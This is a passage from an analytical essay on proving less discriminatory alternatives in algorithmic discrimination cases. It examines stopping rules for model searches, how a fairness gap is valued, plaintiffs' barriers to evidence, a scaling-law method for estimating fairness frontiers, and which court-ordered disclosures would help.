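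The bound should fail in at most 5% of searches. It failed fewer than ten times in all the researchers' simulations when they used true gaps, but when they used measured gaps, it failed more than 5% of the time in ten of 18 combinations of dataset and method, and 48% of the time in the worst case. The ten included methods that limit the gap during training. The researchers think their artificial pools caused this, because each measured gap usually belonged to a single model, and they expect the assumption to hold in practice. They may be right, but a lender can't check because it never sees the true gaps. Until someone has tested the rule in a more realistic setting, a court should treat the 95% as a target rather than a guarantee.

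The bound also covers only the next model. After 158 models, the data are still consistent with each new model having a 5% chance of being better, and with that chance, 20 more models would include a better one 64% of the time. Hays and colleagues reply that each further model costs the same but brings a smaller gain, so if the next one isn't worth training, a longer search isn't either. That is a good reason to stop spending money, but it doesn't prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. FairPlay's experience of finding suitable alternatives in 300 searches but none in 100 is unsurprising. If 300 models are independent draws from one procedure, the best of them has a two in three chance of coming after the first 100.

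### Who decides what a point is worth

The length of the search depends heavily on how much the lender values reducing the gap. If the lender values a one-point reduction at $5,000 instead of $1,000, its threshold falls to a tenth of a point and it has to train 985 models instead of 158.

The cost of searching is just as open to argument. Hays and colleagues estimate that computing time cost about $0.00004 for each of their small models. At that price, a lender that valued a one-point cut at $1 would have to train about 4.6 million models, and the search would cost less than $200. Most of a realistic cost figure is therefore staff time for checking and documentation, which a lender could easily overstate.

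Hays and colleagues take both figures as given. Because their bound is valid at any time, a firm doesn't have to choose them before it starts. This lets honest developers look at the gains so far and decide whether to continue, but it also lets a firm stop early and then pick a value that justifies stopping.

An opponent can run the calculation backwards. Suppose the invented lender stopped after 20 models with a best gap of 10 points, when the bound on the next model's gain was 2.7 points. At $500 per model, the rule would justify stopping only if the lender valued a one-point reduction in the gap at less than about $186. Group B has 2,000 applicants, so a one-point reduction could mean 20 more approvals, each valued at less than about $9. A judge may find it easier to decide whether that value is reasonable than whether 20 models were enough.

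The law offers little help in choosing the value. Hays and colleagues point out that existing statements about cost mostly concern adopting an alternative, while the cost here is that of searching for one.

### What a claimant can see

A deployer can at least run the search. A plaintiff would first need the defendant's exact training environment, and then a lot of time and money, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship.

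*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that developers and deployers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. It also describes a trap in which plaintiffs must show why they need access but can't do so without the information that access would provide.

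The clearest examples come from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where defendants sought it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure. The defence in that case had an example that most defendants lack. A court had forced the release of a similar program's source code, which revealed a flaw that the published method had not.

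A deployer can also argue that the model didn't make the decision. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege under the Fair Housing Act that the insurer examined Black customers' claims more closely. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but argued that employees handled each claim at their own discretion. If the court accepts this, the homeowners may have to sue individually instead of as a class, and few people could afford the experts a statistical case requires.

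Public enforcers have more power, but they don't always get usable records. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that companies often give civil enforcement agencies incomplete or inconsistent information, because of poor documentation or deliberate withholding. An agency may have to reconstruct an old model from fragments of code, and its findings can change depending on which records it obtains.

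### Judging a large model from small ones

Cen and colleagues propose a way for a plaintiff to estimate whether an alternative exists without seeing the contested model or training one of the same size. The method uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or the amount of training data. They designed it for large models that process text or video, such as a tool that screens recorded job interviews, because searching all possible rules is impractical for such inputs.

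The performance measure is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. For each person, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to what happened. If someone repaid, a model that gave them a 90% chance of repaying has a loss of 0.11 for that person, and one that gave them a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51. The fairness gap, Δ, is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

The plaintiff then proceeds as follows:

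1. Train small models on a sample of the data, with fairness penalties of different strengths.
2. Plot each model's loss and gap on test data, and trace the lower edge of the points. This is the frontier for models of that size.
3. If the budget allows, repeat with other model sizes and amounts of data.
4. Fit the constants in the scaling law to these frontiers.
5. Enter the size of the contested model and of its training data, and read off the smallest gap attainable at the contested model's loss.

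If the contested model has a gap of 15 points and the curve gives 9 points at the same loss, it is 6 points from the frontier. The formula has seven constants, C₁ to C₇, so a plaintiff could in principle fit it with only seven small models. For a model with N adjustable weights, trained on D records, it can be written as

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + C₅ × S,

S = −C₆ ln(1 − s) − (1 − C₆) ln s + ½[C₆ s/(1 − s) + (1 − C₆)(1 − s)/s],

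where s = C₇ − Δ. In the theory behind the formula, C₅ is the disadvantaged group's share of all applicants, C₆ is the share of that group with the bad outcome, such as default, and C₇ is the other group's average score. That makes s the disadvantaged group's average score, and S reflects the loss from moving that score away from the group's actual repayment rate. N and D don't appear in S, so a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. This is what would let a plaintiff extend it from small models to large ones.

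To derive the formula, Cen and colleagues imagine training models on artificial data in which membership in the disadvantaged group lowers the odds of a good outcome by an adjustable amount. Reducing that amount produces a model with a smaller gap, but the model has extra loss on real applicants because the artificial data differ from the real data. The derivation assumes that the groups don't differ in their other characteristics and that training fits each version of the artificial data equally well. The first assumption is wrong for most lenders, whose applicants differ by group in income and credit history.

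### How far the curve can stretch

The researchers relaxed that assumption in experiments on synthetic data. They generated 10,000 records with 20 inputs each and made group membership depend on two of the inputs. They then trained neural networks of four sizes, from 8,080 to 423,040 weights, three times each at 100 strengths of fairness penalty, for 1,200 models in all. In two versions of the data, a single set of constants matched the frontiers for all four sizes fairly well.

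That is encouraging, but matching four known frontiers is easier than predicting an unknown one. The largest network was only about 50 times the size of the smallest, while the model in a lawsuit might be thousands of times larger than anything the plaintiff can train. The researchers also kept the amount of data constant, so they didn't test how the curve moves with more data.

Several sets of constants fit the same results. Cen and colleagues give two for one version of the data. At a gap of 10 points, both predict a loss of about 0.38 for a very large network trained on 10,000 records. With a million records, the first predicts −0.12 and the second −0.97. Both are impossible, because cross-entropy loss can't be negative. A plaintiff suing a company with far more data would therefore also have to vary the amount of data used to train the small models and check that the predictions make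 sense.

Even a modest error in the predicted loss can matter. Under the formula, with the invented lender's group sizes and repayment rates, reducing the gap from 15 points to 11 adds only 0.014 to the loss. If the curve were too low by that amount, the 4-point reduction would appear to add no loss. Cen and colleagues give no confidence interval and list this as a limitation.

They call the method conservative because small, imperfectly trained models will understate what is attainable and because their theorem gives an upper limit on the loss. Neither reason makes a fitted curve reliable far beyond the data. They also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve lying entirely below the observed points, since the true frontier must lie there. A defendant's expert would point out that this choice makes an alternative look easier to find.

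The theory also raises two legal difficulties. It lets models use group membership as an input, so the predicted frontier may include results that a lender couldn't lawfully achieve. Its formula compares average scores, so under the reasoning in *Zamlen* a plaintiff would also need to show a smaller gap in approvals.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court may not accept a predicted frontier in place of an actual model. They suggest that the plaintiff could then use the frontier to support a request for more data or access to the model. This seems the better use of the method, because a rough estimate could be enough to meet the standard for obtaining evidence, which is lower than the standard for winning.

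### What disclosure would change

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. In the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with no access succeeded in 1 of 11.

Stewart says that selection effects almost certainly explain the association between access and success, so it can't show how much disclosure would help the people who now lack it. He coded a borderline case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which already suggests a strong case. He counted settlements of $50,000 or more as successes, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. The figures also aren't specific to less discriminatory alternatives.

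What a plaintiff could do at step three depends on what the deployer hands over:

| Disclosure | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Selection rates only | Proof of a disparity, but not of an alternative |
| The size of the model and of its training data, with small samples of training and test data | An estimate of the frontier from small models |
| Past applicants' inputs, groups and known outcomes, with the deployed model's decision on each | Training a candidate and comparing it with the deployed model on the same people |
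| A log of every model the deployer trained, with its gap, performance and cost | A check on whether the deployer stopped too early |
| Supervised use of the deployer's training system | Repeating the search with new seeds or different inputs |

Cen and colleagues ask only for the second row, which they argue is less than plaintiffs have requested in past cases. The third row would help a plaintiff much more, and it doesn't require the deployer to reveal how its model works. But it would expose applicants' personal information, so a court would have to restrict who could see the records.

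Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a deployer that refuses to release its training data might let the plaintiff's expert run tests on the deployer's computers. They propose that courts use the legal claim as a baseline for how much access to allow, so a plaintiff who has to prove that an alternative exists would get enough access to look for one.

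Supervised access has its own problems, as the *New York Times* discovered in its copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching, all the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machines. A court that orders a search on a lender's computers should require backups and say who pays for repeating lost work. It should also order the lender to preserve the contested model, because a routine update could otherwise destroy it.

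The amount of data matters as much as the kind. A plaintiff with a few hundred records might be able to fit a frontier and argue that a better model exists, but may need several thousand to prove that a particular candidate is accurate enough.
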